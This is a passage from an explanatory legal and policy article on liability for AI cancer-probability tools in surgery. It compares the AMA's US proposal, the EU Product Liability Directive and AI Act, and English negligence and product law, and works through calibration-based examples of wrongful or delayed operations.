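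| Surgeon's decision | Outcome | Surgeon's position today | Surgeon's position under the proposal | Vendor's position under the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects a correct 99% | cancer treated late | probably liable unless she had a good reason | protected | not liable, since the output was right |
| Rejects a wrong 99% | patient avoids an unneeded operation | no harm, so no claim | no change | no harm, so no claim |
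| Follows a wrong 60% | benign tissue removed | liable if a competent surgeon would have tested first | protected if she used the tool as intended | liable only if the product is defective |

How well the law would protect a surgeon who rejects a correct 99% output depends on wording that legislators have not yet chosen. A narrow law would stop the patient from arguing that rejecting the AI was negligent in itself, but she could still argue that the scan and the guideline called for surgery. A broad law would block her claim. The patient in the earlier example, with a 71% chance that the delay was the reason she was not cured, would then get nothing from the surgeon, or from the vendor, because its model was right.

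A narrow law would also have to specify whether jurors may hear about the AI's 99% output. If they may, they could still hold it against the surgeon, as Bernstein's mock jurors did with an AI flag.

There is also a problem of definition. A law about declining "recommendations" might not cover a surgeon who saw only a probability.

A surgeon who rejects a 99% output that turns out to be wrong has made the right decision and needs no protection, since a patient who hasn't been harmed has no claim. But she can't know beforehand whether the output is wrong, and a calibrated 99% rarely is. If she has good evidence against it and records her reason, she already has a real defence. Broad protection would therefore make the most difference to surgeons who had no good reason to reject the output.

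The same protection would cover a surgeon who rejects a low probability and removes a lesion that is almost certainly benign.

Under the broader version, a surgeon who followed a wrong 60% output is protected if she used the tool as intended. However, the vendor writes the instructions that define intended use. If the vendor warns there against operating on the output alone, a surgeon who skipped the biopsy would lose her protection.

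In the version NewsBreak reports, liability moves to the vendor only when the product is defective. The surgeon would then have to show that the model was faulty to defend herself, and the vendor would reply that it was calibrated and that 40 in 100 lesions scored at 60% are expected to be benign. If the vendor is right, the surgeon is as exposed to liability as she is today.

### Is a calibrated error a defect?

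Even a calibrated model is expected to make some errors, so it is hard to call one of them a defect. The patient has to show that something was wrong with the model, and one benign result is very weak evidence of that.

A single benign result after a 99% output is much stronger evidence of a defective model than one after a 60% output, though it is still far from proof. If the true cancer rate among a model's 60% outputs is only 50%, a benign result is 1.25 times as likely as it would be with a calibrated model (50% against 40%), which is almost no evidence of a defect. If the true rate among its 99% outputs is 95%, a benign result is five times as likely as it would be with a calibrated model (5% against 1%).

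Proving that a model is miscalibrated requires data from a group of patients. If only 50% of lesions with outputs near 60% were cancer, an expert would need about 190 such lesions with known diagnoses to have an 80% chance of detecting the error. Fewer lesions are needed for outputs near 99%. If the model were calibrated, four or more of 100 lesions with a 99% output would be benign only about 2% of the time. But some models rarely give an output that high, and the vendor or the hospital usually holds the records.

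A calibrated model can still be defective. If it gave every lesion the clinic's average cancer rate, a patient could argue that a reasonable alternative design would have better distinguished cancerous lesions from benign ones. If its probabilities were right on average but too high for younger patients, the vendor's failure to disclose this could make its warnings inadequate.

The AMA's demand for disclosure may be the most useful part of the proposal for patients. It would help with both arguments if the "performance data" included calibration plots for subgroups as well as an AUC. But disclosure can also protect the vendor. Once the vendor has clearly told surgeons that 40 of 100 lesions rated 60% are benign, it has warned them about this error. A patient harmed by the error could then recover damages only from a negligent surgeon, and the AMA wants to protect that surgeon if she used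 the tool as intended.

Most patients in this position would lose nothing under the proposal, because operating on a 60% output is often reasonable and they have no claim now. Patients whose surgeon should have ordered a biopsy would be worse off.

### The case for shifting liability

In a 2025 article in *JAMA Health Forum*, researchers at Johns Hopkins University questioned the expectation that doctors will know when to override an AI. To meet this expectation, a doctor has to follow the AI whenever it is right and reject it whenever it is wrong. Among every 100 lesions with an output of 60%, the surgeon would have to pick out the 40 that are benign. If she has no information that the model lacks, this is impossible, however careful she is.

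The experiments described earlier support this argument. Even experienced doctors followed some wrong outputs, and radiologists often did a poor job of combining an AI's probability with their own reading. Mock jurors judged doctors after learning how the case had ended, which made the right choice look more obvious than it had been. Protection for rejecting AI advice would help surgeons who had good reasons that a jury might not appreciate.

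A surgeon also doesn't choose the software's training data or decide when to update it, and often she doesn't choose the product. In the survey that the AMA (2026) published in March, 85% of doctors wanted to be consulted or directly involved when their organisation adopts AI. Bettelheim reports that the AMA also worries about software making a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, when the doctor may be unable to check what information it used. Yet the public seems to blame the doctor, according to Johns Hopkins research that Bettelheim cites.

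Liability also gives whoever bears it a reason to prevent harm, and Ehrenfeld argued that it should fall on whoever is best placed to do so. A developer that corrects a miscalibrated model protects patients in every hospital that uses it, not just the patients of a surgeon who has learned to distrust it.

This is a good argument for making vendors liable for faults they could have found, but a much weaker one for protecting a surgeon who disregards a sound output, because no change to the software would have prevented the resulting harm.

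Martin Hilbert, who studies the role of algorithms in society at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are already concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do. If he is right, new legislation is less urgent, but the HeartWise decision described earlier gives surgeons little reason to rely on courts to reach that conclusion.

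### Objections to the proposal

Protecting doctors from liability would give them less reason to take an accurate output seriously. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment already gave the AI's output too little weight (automation neglect) without any legal protection. But protection could also reduce defensive medicine. Which effect is larger probably depends on the tool. Protecting doctors who dismiss flags makes more sense for screening software with hundreds of false alarms per extra cancer than for a model whose 99% outputs are nearly always right.

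Patients could also find it harder to get compensation, because claims against developers face the legal obstacles described earlier and cost more to prove. Besides the medical experts and patient records needed for a claim against a surgeon, a patient would need software experts, the developer's internal documents and enough cases to test the model. For someone who lost a small piece of lung and recovered well, this evidence could cost more than the claim is worth. Compulsory insurance would ensure that the developer can pay, but the patient would still have to prove a defect.

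The AMA has an interest in the outcome because it represents the doctors whom the law would protect. In its survey, 81% of doctors used AI professionally, and clear liability rules ranked highest among the regulatory measures they considered essential for trusting and adopting it. The AMA also has a stake in the wider use of clinical AI, because it maintains the billing codes that American hospitals use and, according to National Law Review's *American Medical Association's New AI Billing Codes Draw Nursing Opposition*, has proposed codes for results that algorithms produce without a doctor's involvement. These interests don't make its arguments wrong, but they are a reason to check who would bear the losses if doctors no longer did.

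Another AMA policy makes the proposal harder to defend. Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* reports that in June 2026 the AMA called for AI tools to be "used at the direction of the treating physician". It would be odd for surgeons to keep the final say over an operation but give up responsibility for their decisions. The two policies are compatible only if the liability protection covers only faults that the surgeon could not reasonably have noticed.

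### What hospitals and device makers want

Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring AI systems, because the systems are often too opaque for a hospital to find their flaws. This reason is only partly convincing for a cancer model. A hospital can use the records it holds to compare the model's outputs with pathology results, even though it can't see why the model gave a lesion a 60% probability of cancer.

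AdvaMed, the trade association for device makers, has asked the Food and Drug Administration to keep its current approach to evaluating devices that use generative AI. It opposes post-sale monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's actual risk. That position is mainly about regulation, but it also matters for lawsuits because patients will have less evidence that a model was miscalibrated if vendors don't have to monitor their models after sale.

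Hospitals can get some of what the AMA wants through contracts, without a new law. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* recommends that they negotiate for indemnification, adequate insurance for the developer, and the removal of disclaimers from the developer's terms of use. According to KFF, a California law requires health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgement when they use AI. Such a law can protect a surgeon from an employer who insists that she follow the output, but it does not take away a patient's claim against her.

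### Which part of the decision should stay with the surgeon?

Parsons and Rodman (2026) argue in *Annals of Internal Medicine* that a human doctor must still weigh the patient's circumstances and take responsibility for the outcome.

A viewpoint published in the journal *JAMA* in August 2026 takes nearly the opposite position. TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* quotes its prediction that for cognitive medical tasks, AI alone will probably provide better care than doctors, whether or not the doctors use AI. Its authors expect the gap to widen as AI improves and doctors lose skills by relying on it, and they think AI may be ready for many such tasks by 2030. They include medical ethics researchers from the University of Pennsylvania, along with Neal Khosla, chief executive of Curai Health, which provides online medical care using AI, and Vinod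 Khosla, founder of the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures. Both Khoslas stand to gain financially if patients and insurers accept care without doctors.

The prediction is more plausible for estimating a probability than for deciding on surgery. In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists had little to add to the AI's estimates. But even a perfectly accurate 60% doesn't settle whether to operate, because patients weigh the harm of surgery differently. Software could in principle ask patients about this too, but a more accurate estimate of the chance of cancer doesn't replace asking them.

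Neither view supports protecting every surgeon who rejects an output. If AI alone becomes more accurate, such a law would protect worse decisions. If the surgeon must be responsible for the outcome, as Parsons and Rodman argue, she can't also be immune from claims about it. Their view does support protecting a surgeon who waits despite a 99% output because the patient has severe heart disease or has refused the operation after hearing the risks. Malpractice law already gives that surgeon a defence, so a new law would mainly need to make that defence more reliable.

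## European and British law: doctor, hospital and manufacturer

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers of defective software liable to injured patients without proof of fault. This is part of the change that the American Medical Association wants, but the directive gives doctors no protection. Great Britain still relies on a 1987 statute that may not cover software.

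### The Product Liability Directive

Directive 2024/2853 treats software as a product, whether a hospital installs it on its own computers or uses it over the internet. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026), a claimant has to show that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than a person is entitled to expect, or than the law requires. Courts consider the product's instructions and foreseeable uses, among other things.

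As in American law, a single wrong 99% output does not prove a defect. A patient has a better argument if the manufacturer's figures were untrue for patients like her, or for scans from her hospital's machine.

The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, as the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains. Software that a hospital bought in 2024 stays under the old rules, although a major update could bring it under the new ones. Each member state must write the Directive into its own law by that date. A patient can't normally enforce a directive directly against a private company, so her lawyer first has to check whether her country has done so. If it hasn't, the court will apply the old national law and interpret it in line with the Directive as far as the wording allows.

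The rules on evidence may help patients most, because the manufacturer usually holds the test data. Once a patient has made a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the patient suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions.

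The manufacturer owes the patient the same amount even if the surgeon was also at fault, though national law may let it recover some of the money from the surgeon or the hospital. Dental Protection's *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) adds that manufacturers cannot limit this liability by contract. A licence agreement that leaves the final decision to the doctor should therefore protect a European manufacturer much less than a similar one protected the developer in the American HeartWise case.

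### What is left to national law

The Directive does not cover negligence claims against the surgeon or the hospital. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability, which would have helped patients obtain evidence about high-risk AI and prove that someone's fault had caused the harm. The Commission has since withdrawn it, according to SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms*. A patient who sues both the manufacturer and the hospital may therefore be able to use the Directive's presumptions only against the manufacturer.

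National laws can differ widely. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a boy burned by a faulty heated mattress during surgery in Besançon. It held that the product liability rules did not cover the hospital, which had only used the mattress, but that French law could still make the hospital pay without proof of fault. By the same reasoning, a French public hospital might have to pay for harm from faulty diagnostic software even if it had used the software carefully, while a hospital elsewhere might not.

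### What the AI Act asks for

The EU's AI Act regulates how companies build AI and how organisations use it, but it gives patients no right to compensation. Under EU device law, software that informs a diagnosis generally needs approval from an independent body, and this requirement makes it "high-risk" under the AI Act. An amending law delayed the Act's high-risk rules for AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Products already on the market by then will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly. Until then, the existing rules on medical devices apply.

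The table lists the duties most relevant to a cancer probability. Under the AI Act, the hospital is a "deployer", an organisation that uses the system.

| Duty | Who has it | What it could mean for a cancer model |
|---|---|---|
| State the accuracy, and known conditions that affect it, in the instructions | manufacturer | separate results for each make of scanner |
| Build in automatic logs | manufacturer | a record of when the software ran and how it was working |
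| Design for human oversight | manufacturer | a surgeon can understand the output's limits and disregard it |
| Follow the instructions and assign trained staff with authority to oversee the system | hospital | nobody has to operate because the screen shows 99% |
| Use suitable input data, where the hospital controls them | hospital | scans only from machines that the product supports |
| Monitor the system, report risks and stop using it if necessary | hospital | regular comparison of outputs with pathology results |
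| Keep the logs for at least six months | hospital, where it controls them | evidence for an early claim |

The Act does not mention calibration, so a manufacturer might try to meet the accuracy duty by reporting only an AUC. That would be a poor way to comply, because the Act also requires information that helps users interpret the output.

The AI Act requires a hospital to keep its logs for at least six months. That is long enough when a resected lesion turns out to be benign, but far too short when a missed cancer appears two years later. The Product Liability Directive gives a patient three years to sue from when she knows enough to do so. A hospital should therefore keep its logs much longer than six months.

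The Act names automation bias and requires the manufacturer to supply the system in a way that lets those overseeing it remain aware of this bias. The requirement is sensible, but awareness may not help much, since clinicians in one experiment described earlier followed wrong advice even after a warning.

These duties could affect a negligence claim without deciding it. A patient's lawyer could argue that a careful hospital would have monitored the software as the Act requires. Even if the hospital showed that it did, a court might still find that it had missed an obvious problem. In Germany, breaking a statute that protects individuals can itself lead to liability, though it is unsettled whether the AI Act is such a statute. The effect on manufacturers is more direct, because breaking a mandatory safety rule can trigger the Directive's presumption of defect.

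### Following or rejecting a model in Britain

English courts judge a surgeon by the *Bolam* test, named after a 1957 case. Browne Jacobson's *Damned if they do, damned if they don't* explains that the test is whether a responsible body of professionals would have acted in the same way. The later *Bolitho* case added that their opinion must be logically defensible. Courts in Scotland and Northern Ireland apply much the same standard.

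*Bolam* resembles the American respectable-minority rule. If the model gives a 60% probability of cancer, *Bolam* would probably protect a surgeon whether she operated or took a biopsy. At 99%, a surgeon who waits needs support from other surgeons and a reason that makes sense for the patient, such as severe heart disease. Support from surgeons who ignore all software on principle might not satisfy *Bolitho* if the model was well tested and its output matched the scan.

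*Bolitho* also matters for a surgeon who follows the model. The law firm Mills & Reeve thinks that a clinician who relies on software that has staged a cancer wrongly would probably be liable if he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure the advice was correct. A surgeon can't recalculate a neural network's output, so reasonable steps presumably mean checking that the product suits the patient, that the output fits the scan and the other results, and that somebody at the hospital has tested the product.

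In July 2026 a group of barristers published the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a statement on how existing English law would apply to such cases. It isn't binding, but Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* notes that courts have widely cited the taskforce's earlier statements on other technologies. According to Mondaq's *AI Liability*, the taskforce believes that existing law is flexible enough to deal with AI, and that professionals may sometimes be negligent for failing to use AI.

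The patient would still have to prove that using the AI would have made a difference. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) warns that this may be difficult if nobody can recreate what the AI would have produced. Recreating the output should be easier for a cancer model than for a chatbot, because an expert can run the stored scan through the software, provided the manufacturer has kept the version in use at the time.

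### What the patient must be told

A different test applies to consent. Since *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), a doctor has had to take reasonable care to tell the patient about material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably attach significance to it, or if the doctor should realise that this particular patient would. This doesn't depend on what other doctors usually disclose. However, the Supreme Court held in *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023) that the *Bolam* test still determines which alternatives are reasonable.

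At 60%, a surgeon should normally tell the patient about the 40% chance that the lesion is benign, and about a biopsy if responsible surgeons would consider one. At 99%, a biopsy may not be a reasonable alternative, and the surgeon can say so. If the 99% figure later proves wrong, she has not necessarily breached her duty by repeating it, because the law requires only reasonable care. Her legal position would be weaker if she knew that nobody had tested the model at her hospital and did not tell the patient.

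It is less clear whether the doctor must tell the patient that the figure came from AI. Basile and colleagues, writing about European orthopaedics, argue that a doctor who does not explain AI's part in recommending an operation may breach the duty to inform, partly because the patient may lose the chance of a second opinion. This argument is much stronger when the output is the main reason for operating than when it only confirms an obvious cancer.

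### Is software a product under the 1987 Act?

The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers in Great Britain liable for defective products without proof of fault. The Act defines a product as "any goods or electricity", including components of other products (Marks & Clerk, *Law Commission Consulting On Changes To Product Liability Law*, 2026). Goods include substances, growing crops, ships, aircraft and vehicles, but software is not listed. In *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (2026), Phillips doubts that the Act covers standalone software.

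A patient's rights could therefore depend on how the hospital bought the software. If it came built into a CT scanner, she could argue that the scanner was a defective product. If the hospital downloaded the same program separately, the manufacturer could reply that the Act does not apply. She could still sue the manufacturer for negligence, but would have to prove that it was careless.

The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms to the government, called the Act "no longer fit for purpose" in its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025). On 8 October 2026 it opened a consultation on treating software and AI systems as products. The consultation runs until 14 January 2027 and a final report is due in late 2027, according to the Law Commission's *Product liability*. The law is therefore unlikely to change before 2028.

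One of its proposals goes beyond the definition and covers cases in which a defect is exceptionally hard to prove. According to Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?*, the manufacturer could either accept the alleged defect and pay reduced damages, starting at 50%, or take on the burden of disproving it. If the defect is the only issue in dispute and legal costs are ignored, then at the 50% rate the manufacturer does better to fight when its chance of disproving the defect is above 50%. A company with good calibration data for the hospital's scanner would probably fight, while one that had never tested the scanner would have reason to accept.

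Unlike the rest of the UK, Northern Ireland is still covered by the EU's product liability law. A patient harmed by a program in Belfast could soon have a very different claim from a patient harmed by the same program in Glasgow.

### Are doctors a "liability sink"?

Medical Protection, which supports doctors facing negligence claims, warned in a June 2026 report that doctors who use AI could bear all of the legal responsibility for harm, even when the system was defective (*"Widening gulf" between AI and the law could leave NHS and doctors exposed to claims*, 2026). The edition for dentists calls the clinician a potential "liability sink". Medical Protection wants legislation that clearly classifies AI systems as products.

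In a 2024 article, *Clinicians risk becoming "liability sinks" for artificial intelligence*, Tom Lawton and colleagues argued that a clinician who merely checks an AI's recommendations has little control over them but remains legally accountable. The idea resembles the "moral crumple zone" described by the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, in which a human operator takes the blame when an automated system fails.

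Dental Protection describes a hypothetical case similar to a resection that turns out to be benign. A patient has a sensitive tooth, and the dentist can see nothing wrong. AI software detects decay on an X-ray, so she drills into the tooth but finds none, and the tooth later breaks. The pain was coming from a failing filling in another tooth. Dental Protection concludes that the manufacturer should share liability, which seems fair if the software was defective. But the dentist might also have found the failing filling with a more careful examination.

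The warning applies more to private practice than to the National Health Service (NHS). An NHS surgeon's employer is normally liable for her negligence, and NHS Resolution, which manages claims against the NHS in England, confirms that its schemes cover care involving AI. Compensation would normally come from public funds, though the surgeon could still face a complaint or an investigation by her regulator. A private surgeon relies on insurance or an organisation such as Medical Protection, which therefore has a financial interest in shifting liability to manufacturers.

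In June the health department told Pulse, a magazine for general practitioners, that NHS Resolution was still drafting guidance on AI and liability. Under the guidance, now on NHS Resolution's website, AI supports clinical judgement and does not replace it unless someone has explicitly authorised that use, and a manufacturer may be liable for a malfunction. The guidance helps hospitals understand their cover but does not change the law.

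The website's current version dates from 10 September 2026, the day the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare published its report (Edmunds, 2026, *NHS Resolution supports publication of national AI Commission report*). One of the Commission's 44 recommendations is that contracts between manufacturers and health care providers should clearly divide their responsibilities (Mondaq, *Regulating AI In Healthcare*). Such contracts could settle who checks the software after a hospital buys a new scanner, which is the problem in the next example.

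### A healthy kidney removed at 99%

Suppose a hospital buys a new model in 2027 that uses CT scans to estimate the probability that a kidney mass is cancerous. The model is calibrated on the scanners the manufacturer tested, but on this hospital's scanner only 70 of 100 masses with an output of 99% are cancerous. A surgeon sees 99% and removes a man's kidney without a biopsy, but the mass is benign.

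An error like this is realistic. In the Swiss mammography study, Blum and colleagues found that the same AI gave average scores of 16.6 on Siemens machines, 15.8 on GE machines and 6.4 on Philips machines, after adjusting for differences between the women. The best cut-off was 37 for Siemens and 16 for Philips. The scores were too low on the Philips machines, but if the developer had set its scale using those machines, scores would have been too high on the other two makes. One of the six screening sites also changed its machine during the study.

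Whoever the man sues, he has to show that a correct output would have saved his kidney. The biopsy assumed at the start comes back negative for 95 of 100 benign lesions, and a negative result would have lowered the probability of cancer from 70% to 20%. The surgeon could then reasonably have monitored the mass instead of removing the kidney. But if she would have operated at 70% without a biopsy, and that was competent care, the software's error made no difference and all his claims probably fail.

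His claim against the surgeon is probably the weakest. She could not see the calibration error on the scan, and under *Bolam* it is enough for her defence that responsible surgeons would have operated on a mass that looked like cancer and had an output of 99%. Courts in EU countries would apply their own negligence rules, but would probably ask a similar question about competent care. Evidence of what she knew about the model's local performance could hurt her case, for example if the hospital had warned her that nobody had tested it on the scanner, or if several of her own patients with outputs of 99% had turned out to have benign masses.

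The hospital was in a better position to find the error because it had both the outputs and the pathology reports. If only 70% of masses with an output of 99% are cancer, there is an 85% chance of at least two benign results among the first ten operations. With a calibrated model, this would happen less than one time in 200. So even a very small audit would probably have led the hospital to stop and investigate.

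If the man was one of the first patients, no audit could have warned the hospital in time. He would have to argue that it should have tested the model before surgeons saw its outputs, perhaps by running it in the background for some months. Whether reasonable care required this depends on what competent hospitals do and on the model's instructions. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) argues that responsibility should rest on validation by institutions and on explainability, and that good statistical performance alone isn't enough. This would support the patient's claim, since a high average accuracy doesn't show how accurate the model is on images from this scanner.

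An NHS trust could not avoid liability by blaming the developer, because it owes patients a duty that it can't delegate, as Burges Salmon explain. In an EU country, the result would depend on national law. If the operation took place after 2 August 2028 and the AI Act applied to the product, the man could also rely on the hospital's duty to monitor the product.

To win against the manufacturer in an EU country that has implemented the Directive, the man has to show that the model was less safe than people could expect on that scanner. The most useful evidence would be the manufacturer's calibration results for each scanner and any reports from other hospitals, which a court could order it to disclose. If the manufacturer promised in its instructions that the model worked with any CT scanner, he has a strong case. If it excluded this scanner, his case against the hospital becomes stronger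 instead.

If the court accepts that proof is excessively difficult, the patient has to show only that a defect is likely. Suppose one in 100 installations has a calibration error as large as this one, so that 30% of masses with a 99% output are benign, and the rest are calibrated, so that only 1% are. One benign mass after a 99% output is then 30 times as likely with the error as without it, but it raises the probability of an error only from 1% to 23%. If three of the hospital's first ten patients with that output had benign masses, the probability would be about 96%, so other patients' results could decide his case.

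In Great Britain, the manufacturer could argue that downloaded software isn't a product under the 1987 Act. The man would then have to prove negligence, for example by showing that a careful developer would have tested the software with this common make of scanner. UK Human Rights Blog's *National Commission calls for evidence on the regulation of AI in healthcare* (2026) notes that since June 2025, manufacturers have had to monitor medical devices in use and investigate serious problems. If another hospital had reported too many benign results and the manufacturer had done nothing, the man would have good evidence of negligence.

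The hospital should keep the original scan, the output and the software's version number, and ask the manufacturer to keep a copy of that version. If the manufacturer later corrects the model, an expert can run the scan through both versions to see what the output should have been. Berz argues that courts may draw conclusions against a party that fails to preserve or disclose information under its control, so a hospital or manufacturer that deletes these records could damage its defence.
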